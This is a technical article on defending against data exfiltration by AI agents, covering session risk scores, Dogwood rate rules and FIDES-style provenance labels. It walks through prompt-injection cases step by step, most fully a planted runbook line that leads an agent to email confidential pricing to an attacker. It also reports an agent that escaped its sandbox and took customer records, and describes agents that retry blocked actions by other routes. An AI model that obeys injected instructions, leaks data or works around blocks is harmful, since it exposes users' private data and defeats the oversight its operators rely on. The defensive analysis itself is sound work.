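# Session risk scores and data provenance tracking as defences against data leaks by AI agents

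## How does an AI agent leak data, and why do single-action checks miss it?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling outside software and reading the results until it finishes a task. Companies give agents access to mailboxes, shared drives and customer databases, and often let the same agents send email or fetch web pages. An agent with both kinds of access can send private data to someone not entitled to it, which security engineers call exfiltration. Two defences against this are session risk scores and data provenance tracking. A session risk score rises as the agent does risky things, and outgoing actions are blocked once it passes a limit. Provenance tracking records where each piece of data came from and uses that origin to decide whether to allow an action. Both defences address the problem that an agent can leak data through a series of steps that each look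 harmless.

### The agent loop

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how data passes between agents' tools, describes the agent's loop as reasoning, action and observation. The model reads the user's request, makes a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. A tool call is the model's request to run an outside function, such as reading a file or sending an email, with details the model fills in. The software around the model runs the function, so a defence can intervene at that point. A session is one continuous run of the agent on a task, including its history of messages and tool calls.

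Suppose a user asks an agent to find a figure in a file and email it to a colleague. The file's contents pass through the model on the way to the email, and the model determines how much of them to copy. In ordinary software, a programmer fixes that path in advance, so an auditor can read the code to see where the data will go. An agent's model determines the path at run time, so Lin and colleagues argue that the practical way to find out where the data goes is to monitor the agent as it runs.

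Engineers describe such a path by its source, where data enters the agent, and its sink, an action through which data can leave or cause harm. Lin and colleagues use "source" for a function that fetches the user's information, while OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses it for an attacker's way of influencing the system, such as a web page the agent will read. A deliberate theft needs both kinds of source, since the secrets and the attacker's instructions usually arrive from different places.

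### Instructions hidden in data

According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the root of the problem is that a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of text. Models are useful because they follow instructions written in plain language, but they cannot reliably tell whether an instruction came from their operator or from a page they were summarising. Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack that exploits the same mixing of trusted and untrusted input in databases. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no direct access to the agent hides instructions in content it will read, and the agent follows them.

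The attack does not work every time, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different runs. An operator can lower the odds of success by telling the model to ignore instructions it finds in documents. Willison objects that an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in endlessly many ways, so nobody can be confident that the warning will stop the next one.

Willison argues that a prompt injection can lead to data theft only if three conditions hold together: the agent can read private data, it also takes in text that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. Any two are not enough. An agent that reads private files and hostile web pages but cannot send anything out may obey the attacker, but the data stays where it is. If an agent reads hostile pages and can send email but has no private data, there is nothing to steal. An agent that has private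 files and an email tool but reads only text its owner wrote gives an attacker no way to inject instructions.

Useful agents tend to need all three, and a single tool can supply them. A mailbox holds private data, and anyone who knows the address can write to it. Willison's other example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, which could read public issues filed by strangers, open private repositories, and publish proposed code changes. An agent can also leak data without appearing to send a message. If it loads an image from a web address that contains the stolen text, the attacker's server receives the text in the request.

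OpenAI has published an example of an attack that outside researchers reported to it in 2025. The attacker sent a ChatGPT user an email written as a friendly follow-up about restructuring materials. The email listed ordinary office tasks, such as finalising role descriptions, but also asked the reader to find an employee's full name and address in an HR message. It said the user's assistant had full authorisation to submit these details to a "compliance validation system". The user had asked ChatGPT only to research the day's emails for anything about a new employee process. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time.

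Researchers demonstrated this attack, and no thief is known to have used it, but it shows why filtering incoming text is hard. OpenAI reports that "AI firewalls", which try to separate malicious inputs from regular ones, usually miss attacks this well developed. The email contains no string that marks it as malicious. Recognising it is about as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do so. OpenAI adds that most of the attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

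More recent cases follow the same pattern. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes attacks that begin with an email the victim never opens. Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, retrieves the email while answering a legitimate request, and the data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft had patched all three routes by mid-November 2026, and Cato, the security company that found them, knows of no real attacks. But Google and Forcepoint researchers reported in spring 2026 that attackers were using the same technique, indirect prompt injection, against live systems elsewhere, according to Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*.

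### The vendor-review agent

A small worked example makes it easier to see where a check could intervene. Sinha and Zaharia, in *Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks*, published by the software company Databricks, built an agent that helps a procurement team review its suppliers. The agent has three tools:

- `read_runbook` fetches the team's review checklist from a shared wiki.
- `read_document` opens a vendor document from the internal drive.
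- `send_report` emails the finished summary to the reviewers. It takes a recipient, a subject and a body.

The user asks the agent to run this quarter's vendor risk review, which is a routine request. But the attacker has added a line to the final step of the runbook. It is presented as a records-retention rule, with an instruction to send a copy of the summary to an external compliance archive at an address the attacker controls. The attacker could be a malicious insider, a vendor or someone with a stolen password, because many people can edit the wiki and vendors sometimes help maintain it.

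All three of Willison's conditions are present. The vendor documents are private, the wiki is open to tampering, and the agent can send email. Without a defence, the run goes as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | What a check on this step alone sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls `read_runbook` and receives the checklist, planted line included | A read of the team's own wiki |
| 2 | Calls `read_document` for the first vendor document | A permitted read from the internal drive |
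| 3 | Calls `read_document` for the second | Another permitted read |
| 4 | Writes the summary, which includes confidential pricing terms | No tool call, only the model writing text |
| 5 | Calls `send_report` with the outside address as recipient | A report going out through the tool for sending reports |

The email went through. Sinha and Zaharia had pointed the outside address at a small capture server on the same machine, so they could confirm that the agent had actually sent the data and not just claimed to.

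The agent has permission to take every step, and an honest review might include any of them. A safety classifier could easily block a direct order to email the customer list to an obviously hostile address. In what Sinha and Zaharia call a slow-burn attack, the attacker instead splits the goal into ordinary steps that do harm only in combination. The model's safety training did not help because the planted line reads like routine compliance work.

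The check at step 5 has access only to the recipient, subject and body. Those fields don't show that the recipient's address came from a wiki page rather than the user, or that the prices in the body came from a confidential document. Both facts were available at steps 1 to 3, before there was anything to object to. A check that looks at one action at a time never evaluates the message together with those facts.

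Sinha and Zaharia's claim that no single-action rule could have caught this attack seems too strong. A rule allowing `send_report` to send only to the review distribution list would have blocked step 5 without any record of the earlier steps. Such a rule suits an agent with a few fixed correspondents. It is much less useful for an agent whose job includes writing to new people outside the company, and it doesn't stop an agent from sending a legitimate recipient data they shouldn't see. The example also comes from a company demonstrating its own product, whose session risk score stops the email in a second run. The one unprotected run shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would.

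### Leaks without an attacker

Agents often leak data to legitimate recipients, at least under test conditions. Lin and colleagues studied what they call data over-exposure, in which an agent passes on more than the user asked for and more than the task needs, with no attacker involved. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to take the payment date and amount from a transaction record and email them to an auditor. The file-reading tool returns the whole record, and the agent also sends the auditor the credit card number and security code. Lin and colleagues blame tools that return far more than any one task requires and models that are poor at distinguishing what is appropriate to share in context.

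Their definition is a piece of set arithmetic:

$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

Here $D_{total}$ is everything the agent retrieved at the source, and $D_{trans}$ is what it transmitted to the sink. $D_{int}$ is the data the user meant to send, and $D_{nec}$ is the data the sink strictly needs to do its work. Data is over-exposed if the agent retrieved and sent it but it is in neither $D_{int}$ nor $D_{nec}$. In the auditor's case, the card number and the code are over-exposed.

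To measure how often this happens, Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from a public marketplace and used them to identify the four most common kinds of work. They built one agent for each kind, with 121 functions between them, and ran all four on GPT-5.1. Their system, AgentRaft, maps which functions can feed data to which others and traces every chain from a source to a sink. For each chain, it writes five user requests designed to make the agent follow that chain while asking for only some of the available data. It marks the remaining fields at the source and checks whether they reach the sink. Three language models then vote on whether each transmitted field was necessary. On a hand-checked sample, about 97% of the fields flagged by the vote were real over-exposures, and the vote missed fewer than 2% of the real ones.

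AgentRaft found over-exposure in 347 of 608 chains (57%) and 1,158 of 3,035 individual requests (38%). The rate for requests was presumably lower because a chain could count as affected even if not all five of its requests leaked. In the requests that did leak, the agent should have held back 65% of the fields it sent.

The 57% is a share of the possible paths between tools. The researchers deliberately exercised each path, but people do not use them all equally. The researchers also used their own agents, because commercial products do not expose the internal traces that the method requires, and the personal data was synthetic. The figure therefore does not measure how likely an office assistant is to overshare on a given day. The 38% is somewhat closer to that, but it too comes from requests written to provoke the behaviour. The study does establish that a capable model, given an honest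 request and no hostile text, often fails to separate what it was asked to send from what it happened to read.

The same thing has reportedly happened outside the laboratory. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that a coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file, read all the computer's variables, and leaked live passwords. A defence that only looks for injected instructions would have missed this leak because there were none.

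### Stopping a leak and explaining it

A company that runs agents needs a defence that blocks leaks before the data goes out and helps an investigator work out what happened if one gets through. A recent breach at WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, illustrates that these are separate jobs. An outside agent got into an internal sales tool and took customer records. The breach did not involve prompt injection.

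Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to October 25. On October 30 the agent retrieved records in bulk, and WorkOS noticed an unusually high volume of database queries, traced them to the sales tool and removed public access to it. The query volume was enough for WorkOS to cut off access, but its explanation of the cause, given on November 6, depended on a security researcher coming forward to say that an agent running hacking benchmarks had escaped its test environment.

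Attribution, or explaining a leak, means answering four questions: which data left, where it came from, what caused the agent to send it, and who authorised the action. The answers are easy for the vendor-review agent because Sinha and Zaharia staged the attack. The pricing terms left, and they came from the vendor documents on the internal drive. The extra line in the runbook caused the agent to email them. The user had authorised a vendor review, but nobody with the authority to approve a copy for an outside archive had done so.

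An investigator who starts from the sent email has the first answer and must reconstruct the other three. Blocking and attribution also differ in timing. Blocking requires a decision just before `send_report` runs, and a crude signal may be enough. Attribution can take days, but it depends on records that somebody chose to keep during the session. If the defence stops the email but keeps no record of why the agent tried to send it, the planted line stays in the wiki, where the agent can read it again during the next quarter's review.

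## How do session risk scores and rate rules work?

When an agent tries to send something, a check can take the agent's earlier steps into account only if a program has recorded them. That record can be as small as one number. In the vendor-review example, a count of the confidential documents the agent had opened would have been enough to raise doubts about the email.

### State, event, decision

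Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues, in *Contextual Policies in Omnigent*, give the general form. Omnigent is an open-source layer from Databricks that wraps around coding assistants and other agents and intercepts their tool calls. An operator writes a policy as a function, which takes the stored state of the session and the next event and returns an updated state and a decision:

$$(s_t, d_t) = f(s_{t-1}, e_t)$$

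The event $e_t$ might be a tool call or its result. The state $s_t$ is whatever the policy stores about the session so far. The decision $d_t$ is to allow the action, deny it, or ask, which means pausing until a person approves. An Omnigent policy can also rewrite a message and let it through. The Omnigent server keeps the state between events and passes it back to the function each time. An ordinary permission rule is the same function without $s$, so it always returns the same decision for the same call.

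Risk scores and rate rules store numbers, such as a running score, a count of calls or a sum of money. Other policies store yes-or-no flags. *Innocent until combined*, by Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja, presents one such policy to detect Willison's three conditions.

Risk scores for access control are older than AI agents. Zaharia and colleagues note that security teams commonly use them to manage access for people, and many tools for human users take account of a user's history as well as the current action. In 2007, Cheng and colleagues proposed quantified risk-adaptive access control to replace the yes-or-no check of a person's clearance against a document's classification. Their system estimated the risk of each access as a number, allowed low-risk requests, refused high-risk ones and attached safeguards to those in between. The "ask" decision in an agent policy similarly covers the cases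 between allowing and refusing.

### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

The function has to run outside the agent. If the operator instead wrote "send nothing after reading two confidential documents" into the model's instructions, a prompt injection could cause the model to ignore that rule.

Sinha and Zaharia asked their protected agent to switch off its policy, and it could not. Omnigent gives the agent one tool for browsing policies and one for adding them, but none for editing or removing them. A person must approve any addition. If one policy allows an action and another denies it, the denial applies, so a lenient policy would not help the agent even if a person approved it.

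AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, puts its version at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that the policy engine looks up the relevant history for each call, evaluates the rules against it, and returns allow or deny. If the tool runs successfully, the engine adds the call and its result to the history. The agent has no access to the rules or the stored history. The protection, which AWS describes as tamper-proof, covers only calls that go through the gateway. If the agent has another route to the internet, the engine can't count or block what the agent sends that way.

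### Adding up risk

Omnigent's built-in risk score adds points for events the operator considers risky:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + w(e_t)$$

Here $w(e_t)$ is the number of points for the event. The operator also lists the actions to watch and sets a threshold $\theta$. The policy denies a watched action if $S_t \geq \theta$ and does not affect other actions. For the vendor-review agent, Sinha and Zaharia assigned 30 points to each `read_document` call, set the threshold at 50, and watched only `send_report`.

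| Event | Points | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_runbook` returns the checklist with the planted line | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| `read_document`, first vendor document | 30 | 30 | Allow |
| `read_document`, second vendor document | 30 | 60 | Allow |
| `send_report` to the attacker's address | 0 | 60 | Deny |

The policy stops the email that went through in the unprotected run. But the score is 60 whether or not anyone has tampered with the runbook, because reading it adds no points. The recipient does not affect the score either. An honest review of the same two documents, emailed to the reviewers' own distribution list, also reaches 60, and the policy denies that email too. This is a false block, a legitimate action that the defence refuses or holds for approval, and it would happen at every quarterly review.

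Sinha and Zaharia propose setting the policy to ask for approval instead of denying the action. The legitimate report and the attacker's email then both need a person's approval. This works if the approver notices the strange address. Zaharia and colleagues argue against asking about every action because people tire of approval prompts. A risk score triggers fewer prompts than that, but for this agent it would still trigger a prompt on every normal run.

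The policy can also let a leak through. After one document the score is 30, and the agent can email that document's contents to anyone, including the attacker. If the planted line had told the agent to send a copy after each document, it would have emailed the first vendor's pricing terms to the attacker before the score reached 50.

An operator can reduce this problem by giving riskier events more points. Zaharia and colleagues suggest a point or two for a routine tool call and far more for a document marked highly confidential. If reading the pricing document added 50 points, one read would be enough to stop the email, but it would also stop every legitimate report that drew on that document.

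When only one kind of event adds to the score, the score is a counter. Any threshold from 31 to 60 has the same effect as 50, blocking the email after the second read but not after the first. A score does more than a counter when it combines different kinds of events. In another of Zaharia and colleagues' demonstrations, a web search raises the score to the threshold, and the agent then needs approval to send an email that it could have sent without approval before the search.

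### Letting risk fade

A score that can only rise will eventually restrict any long session. If each routine call adds one or two points, an agent reaches a threshold of 50 after 25 to 50 calls, even if it has read nothing sensitive. Some systems therefore let old evidence expire.

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for agents that run on the OpenClaw framework. PRISM's risk score mostly measures how suspicious the text around the agent is, whereas Omnigent's example measures how much sensitive material the agent has read. PRISM searches messages and tool results for patterns such as phrases meant to override the agent's instructions or extract credentials. It can send a suspicious tool result to a separate scanner, which may use a language model. The scanner's verdict can raise the session's risk score. If the scanner fails, PRISM adds a limited amount of risk and lets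 the session continue.

Each risk entry has a lifetime set by the operator, and PRISM periodically deletes expired entries. With a lifetime of ten minutes, for example, a suspicious page fetched at 10:00 would no longer count against a tool call at 10:15. PRISM also keeps the risk from a conversation's incoming and outgoing messages separate from the risk tied to a session's prompts and tool calls. Otherwise, unrelated sessions on a shared channel could inherit each other's risk.

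PRISM responds in stages as a session's risk rises:

- At a low level, it adds a warning to the model's prompt not to obey instructions found in fetched content or tool results.
- At a higher level, it blocks high-risk tools.
- At a higher level still, it blocks the agent from starting sub-agents, which are further agents that take on part of the task.

It can also stop an outgoing message if the conversation has accumulated too much risk. The blocks work regardless of what the model does, while the warning only helps if the model heeds it.

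PRISM would probably let the vendor-review attack through. Its patterns would be unlikely to match the planted line, because the line neither tells the agent to ignore its instructions nor asks for a password. The scanner only receives text that the patterns have already flagged, so the risk would probably still be zero when the agent called `send_report`. PRISM would also let an honest review through, which is an advantage over the Omnigent policy.

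Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, let risk fade gradually instead of deleting it at a fixed time. Their system protects agents that handle financial work such as loans and transfers. It scores each of the user's messages from 0 to 1 and updates a session total:

$$C_k = \max(\sigma_k,\ \gamma_k C_{k-1})$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the risk of the user's $k$-th message, and $\gamma_k$ is normally 0.7. The old total therefore shrinks by 30% with each message, and the new message's score replaces it if that score is larger. Three things count as signs of deliberate deception: a reference to something the session doesn't support, a claim to be in a test or debug mode, and a phantom approval code. Once any of these has appeared, $\gamma_k$ is 1 for the rest of the session, so the total never falls and an attacker can't wait for it to decay.

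The table shows the total when only the first message raises any signal.

| Message | Weak signal (0.30) | Pressure or urgency (0.85) | False claim of test mode (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

FinHarness labels a total of 0.5 or more "unsafe" and a total from 0.25 up to 0.5 "uncertain". The pressure in the middle column therefore counts as unsafe for two messages and uncertain for two more. FinHarness adds the label and the signals behind it to the agent's prompt as evidence, and the agent decides whether to refuse.

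Because the formula takes a maximum, repeated weak signals don't build up. Ten messages in a row at 0.30 leave the total at 0.30. Jia and colleagues deal with slow accumulation through a separate sum over tool calls. Each call gets a score $s_t$, which is the larger of the session total and the risk of the call itself. The risk of the call depends on matters such as the tool's permission level, its parameters, and whether the agent has skipped a verification step. FinHarness then adds up the last five scores:

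$$\sum_{i=t-4}^{t} s_i > 1.0$$

In the worked example, an attacker presses the agent to approve a 20-million-yuan invoice for "technical consulting services". Each step scores 0.22, which is too low to raise an alarm on its own. The total is 0.88 after four steps and crosses the limit at the fifth, when it reaches 1.10. The agent then receives the accumulated evidence and passes the case to a human. The margin is thin, since five steps at 0.20 add up to exactly 1.00 and would not cross the limit however long the attack went on.

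FinHarness judges every tool call with a language model, normally GPT-4o-mini, and switches to the stronger GPT-4o when the sum exceeds 1.0. Exceeding this limit does not itself block a call. FinHarness blocks the call if the judge finds it unsafe, and returns an uncertain verdict to the agent as advice. The threshold therefore controls how closely FinHarness examines a call, and a false alarm does less harm than in Omnigent's policy. Calls at the second-lowest permission level score at least 0.30 each, so four ordinary ones in a row are enough to trigger the switch to GPT-4o, but the work can still go ahead.

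### Limits on rates and totals

Rate rules count things that already have units, such as emails, recipients or dollars. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for writing such rules. It extends Cedar, an earlier AWS language whose rules evaluate each request on its own. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood has four operators for common patterns. The right-hand column shows how someone running an agent might use each one against leaks.

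| Operator | What it computes over a time window | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly` | Whether a matching event happened | No outside email within an hour of opening a confidential file |
| `count_within` | How many matching events happened | No more than 20 emails an hour |
| `count_distinct_within` | How many different values appeared | No more than five different recipients a day |
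| `sum_within` | The total of some quantity | No more than 500 customer records a day |

When a request arrives, Dogwood's interpreter works out these values from the session's history and passes them to Cedar, which makes the decision. AWS sells the same mechanism as "temporal policies" in AgentCore, its service for running agents.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example of a budget rule that forbids `transfer_funds` once the session's transfers over the past five minutes, including the one being requested, total at least 3,000. If the agent makes transfers of 1,000 within that window, the first two go through, but the engine denies the third because it would bring the total to 3,000. A companion rule in the same guide limits the number of calls, but it applies only when the count exceeds three, so the engine allows the third call and denies the fourth.

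The engine records the denied transfer as an error, so it does not count towards the total. The window moves forward with time, so the first transfer drops out after a little over five minutes and the agent can make another. At this pace it could move about 24,000 an hour without breaking the rule. A five-minute window limits how fast the agent can act, but capping the total requires a longer window. AgentCore allows windows of up to 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, and counts each session separately.

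Rate rules are best suited to bulk theft. A limit on database queries can automatically detect the kind of activity that alerted WorkOS to its breach. But in the vendor-review attack, the agent reads two documents and sends one email, which is a normal rate. Dogwood could still block that email with a rule against calling `send_report` after two document reads in the past day. In that example, the rule would have the same results as Omnigent's score, including wrongly blocking the honest report.

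AgentCore's engine returns only allow or deny, so a Dogwood rule handles human approval by checking the history for it. In AWS's example of a private-banking agent, a trade of 25,000 dollars or more goes through only if an advisor has approved one and no trade has completed since, so each approval covers one trade.

Dogwood rules can also compare the details of two events. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup in the session returned. A similar rule could restrict the vendor-review agent to addresses returned by a staff directory, which would block the planted address without blocking the honest report. Such a rule goes beyond counting because it checks where a value came from. It requires an exact match, so it works for an address but would not match pricing terms that the model had reworded in its summary.

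These rules are short but easy to get wrong. AWS's private-banking tutorial describes a $60,000 cap on a session's trades, under which trades of $15,000 and $22,000 go through but another of $30,000 does not. However, the code printed for the rule adds up a cost field from the agent's price lookups instead of its trades. Another rule should stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from the advisor. As printed, it blocks trades if the advisor has been in contact within the last 15 minutes and permits them otherwise. Cedar comes with automated reasoning tools for analysing a set of rules, but InfoQ reports that they do not support Dogwood's time-based conditions. Operators therefore have to rely more on testing, and AgentCore has a log-only mode that records a rule's decisions without enforcing them.

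### Counting refusals

Earlier denials can also be a useful signal. If a policy denies an email and the agent immediately tries to upload the same file, the upload deserves more suspicion than it would on its own. Omnigent's risk score would stop the upload only if the operator had also put the upload tool on the watched list.

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that holds each tool call until it has decided to allow, block or defer it. The gateway records the effects it denies during a session and checks new calls against them. An agent that was blocked from deleting a credentials file might try again with reworded arguments, another tool, or several smaller steps, so the gateway compares calls by their action and target. If a call clearly matches an earlier denial, the gateway applies the operator's policy for repeats. If the match is uncertain and involves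 a different tool, the gateway passes the call to a reviewing agent that can read evidence but cannot take actions.

Simpler versions only count refusals or track the time since one. AWS's guide includes a rule that forbids transfers for three minutes after the engine denies a balance lookup. The documentation for ai-tool-guard, an open-source library, has an example that denies all high-risk tools once a session has had three failures. Such rules are easy to write, but they treat an agent that has made three honest mistakes the same as one that is trying to get around a block.

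### Who chooses the numbers

In most of these systems, the operator chooses the numbers. Omnigent's users decide which actions add points and how many. Customers of the managed version on Azure can use only the built-in policies, according to Microsoft, so they cannot write their own formula. Sinha and Zaharia give no reason for choosing 30 and 50, and their demonstration would work with any threshold between the score after one read and the score after two. The ai-tool-guard documentation describes the meaning of its risk score as "entirely application-defined".

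Limits on calls or money are easier to justify than limits on risk points, which don't correspond to anything measured outside the scoring system. For example, an operator can look up how many emails an ordinary session sends and set the limit somewhat above that.

Jia and colleagues explain their numbers in much more detail. They set the values by hand to reflect increasing severity, from reading to recommending, writing, and overriding a control. They chose the decay rate of 0.7 so that an isolated weak signal, at most 0.30, would fall below the "uncertain" band after one quiet message. A rate of 0.7 does this (0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21), but so does any rate below about 0.83. They fixed the five-step window and the limit of 1.0 before the reported test runs and used the same values on a second benchmark. This is good evidence that they didn't tune those two numbers to the test cases, but it doesn't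 show that the numbers are the best ones.

Their ordering of permission levels also supports taking the maximum score better than it supports adding scores. The levels score 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80. Two calls at 0.55 add up to 1.10 and bring in the stronger judge, while three calls at 0.30 add up to 0.90 and do not. Knowing that writing is riskier than recommending doesn't settle whether two writes are riskier than three recommendations. Any additive score, including Omnigent's, depends on how many calls at one level are as risky as one call at another, and the operator has to judge that.

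An operator can check the choice of threshold by running the policy in log-only mode on ordinary work and counting how often it would have triggered, which gives an estimate of false blocks. Estimating how many leaks the threshold would stop also requires a set of realistic attacks.

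## How do labels and provenance graphs follow data through an agent?

A session score describes the whole session, so once the vendor-review agent has opened two confidential documents, it cannot email anyone. A label is attached to a single piece of data and records who may read it (confidentiality) or who may have influenced it (integrity). In taint tracking, the software around the agent copies labels from inputs to everything derived from them. A check on `send_report` can then use the labels on the recipient and the body instead of a count of the documents the agent has opened. Security engineers call such label-based checks information-flow control.

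### Denning's lattice

The theory behind labels comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), which assigns every file, variable and user a security class that acts as a label. An arrow from class A to class B means that information in A may move into B. A combining operator takes the classes of two inputs and gives the class of anything computed from them. The system is secure if no sequence of operations can move information in a way the arrows don't allow.

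Denning derived the rest from consistency. If a program may copy *a* into *b* and *b* into *c*, it must also be allowed to copy *a* into *c*, because it can already do so in two steps. If *a* and *b* may each flow into *c*, so may a value computed from both. The combined class is therefore the least restrictive one that both inputs can flow into. This class is called the join, written $\sqcup$. A lattice is an ordered set in which every pair of elements has a join and a greatest lower bound.

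A sequence of operations is therefore secure whenever each operation is secure on its own. Every step of the vendor-review attack passed its own check, but those checks didn't use labels. Labels carry the origins of the address and the prices forward to the step where they matter, so a check on one step can be enough.

The simplest lattice has two classes, public and secret. Denning's richer example uses sets of categories, such as medical, financial and criminal records. A summary that draws on someone's medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both.

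### Readers and writers

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to agents. It presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to each piece of data.

| Label | Two-value version | Set version | Join of two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Public or secret | Everyone who may read the data | Intersection |
| Integrity | Trusted or untrusted | Everyone who may have written it | Union |

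Suppose A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another. If the agent combines them, only B and C may read the result. With $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the two sets of readers:

$$S_1 \sqcup S_2 = S_1 \cap S_2 = \{B,C\}$$

A may not see the second document and D may not see the first, so neither may see text drawn from both. If the sets instead listed possible writers, their join would be {A,B,C,D}, because any of the four could have influenced the result. Combining data never adds permitted readers or removes possible writers.

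Somebody has to supply the first labels, and if they are wrong, none of the guarantees that follow hold. Costa and colleagues inferred the readers of an email from its sender and recipients, although they note that someone may have shared it more widely. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) points out that many companies already have usable labels. Mail servers mark messages from outside as external, and Google Workspace and SharePoint can classify documents. An operator can give unlabelled data the most restrictive label.

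### Labels in the agent loop

Costa and colleagues start with a basic agent that tracks labels, then add FIDES's more advanced features. The basic version works as follows:

1. The system message and the user's request start out trusted and public.
2. Each tool returns its result with labels attached. One label can cover the whole result, or each field can have its own.
3. The software adds the result to the conversation history. The history's new label is the join of its old label and the result's label.
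4. The model reads the history and proposes a tool call. The choice of tool and every argument receive the history's label.
5. A policy engine checks those labels and refuses the call if it breaks a policy.
6. If the call goes ahead, its result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Anything the tool writes gets the same label, so a secret that the agent saves and reads back is still secret.

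Step 4 is crude because nobody can say precisely which inputs a language model used. If the agent has read one untrusted page among fifty trusted ones, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through language models as an open problem, and the union of all the input labels as the only safe assumption for now.

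The policy engine can apply two checks before a tool call. The trust check allows a consequential action only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The reader check concerns data leaving through a channel such as an email. If $R$ is the set of people who will receive the data and $S$ is the set of people allowed to read it, the call may proceed only if

$$R \subseteq S$$

If an agent uses only the reader check, an attacker could still use prompt injection to make it send a message, but only to people already entitled to the contents. The trust check alone lets the agent send a secret to someone outside the secret's reader set if only trusted text influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user meant to release it. Deliberately releasing data beyond what its label allows is declassification, and researchers call it robust when untrusted data cannot trigger it.

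### Both checks on the vendor-review agent

Suppose the vendor-review agent's runbook is public, procurement staff and vendor A may read the first vendor document, and procurement staff and vendor B may read the second. Suppose also, for now, that the operator labels the vendor documents trusted. When the agent writes its summary, the reader set contains only procurement staff, which correctly stops either vendor from receiving the other's prices. The reviewers all work in procurement, so they may read the summary.

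The table shows what happens under different labels for the wiki and the documents. An operator could require an email to pass both checks or let it through if it passes either.

| Wiki label | Who may read the documents | Recipient | Trust check | Reader check | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Procurement | Attacker | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Untrusted | Procurement | Reviewers | Deny | Allow | Deny | Allow |
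| Trusted | Procurement | Attacker | Allow | Deny | Deny | Allow |
| Trusted | Procurement | Reviewers | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Untrusted | Anyone | Attacker | Deny | Allow | Deny | Allow |
| Trusted | Anyone | Attacker | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The trust check gives the same answer for the attacker and the reviewers because it depends on what the agent has read, not on who will receive the email. When the wiki is untrusted, it blocks every report, much as the session risk score did. The reader check can distinguish the two recipients, but only if somebody has restricted who can read the documents. If they are on the drive with a default label of "anyone", the reader check allows the agent to send the pricing terms to the attacker.

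The right label for the wiki depends on how the operator combines the checks. If an email must pass both checks, labelling the wiki untrusted blocks the honest report. If passing either check is enough, labelling the wiki untrusted gives the right result for both recipients, as long as the documents are restricted. Labelling it trusted, however, lets the attacker's email through even when the documents are labelled correctly. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the email tool send a message that passed either check, but a message containing an untrusted link automatically failed the reader check.

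In Sinha and Zaharia's example, vendors sometimes help maintain the runbook on a company's wiki. The example is built around a mistake the company could easily make, which is to label the wiki trusted because it believes outsiders can't edit it. A label listing the possible writers would work better than "trusted" because it would include the vendors. The vendor documents may also be untrustworthy, since vendors presumably wrote parts of them. If the operator labels those documents untrusted, the trust check refuses every report, whatever the wiki's label.

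### Hiding results in variables

In the basic version, the history never loses a restrictive label, which security researchers call label creep. Once the agent has read an untrusted page, the trust check blocks every consequential action for the rest of the session, including those unrelated to the page.

FIDES limits how restrictive the history's label becomes by keeping some tool results out of the model's context. If a result would make the label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can use that name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES substitutes the real text just before the tool runs. The history keeps its old label because the model has not received the text. FIDES does this field by field, so the model still receives the trusted parts of a result.

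Suppose a user asks the agent to read the top three emails and send them to a colleague on Slack. The model calls the email tool, receives a variable name, and passes that name to the messaging tool as the message body. Only the user's request has influenced the choice of tool and recipient. The body is still untrusted, but a policy can allow an untrusted body if it requires a trusted recipient.

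If the user wants a summary of the emails, FIDES passes the variable to a separate, isolated model that has no tools, and stores its answer in another variable. Willison proposed this split between a planning model and an isolated one in 2023. A hostile email can still spoil the summary, for example with an instruction to return nothing, but it can't change who receives the summary.

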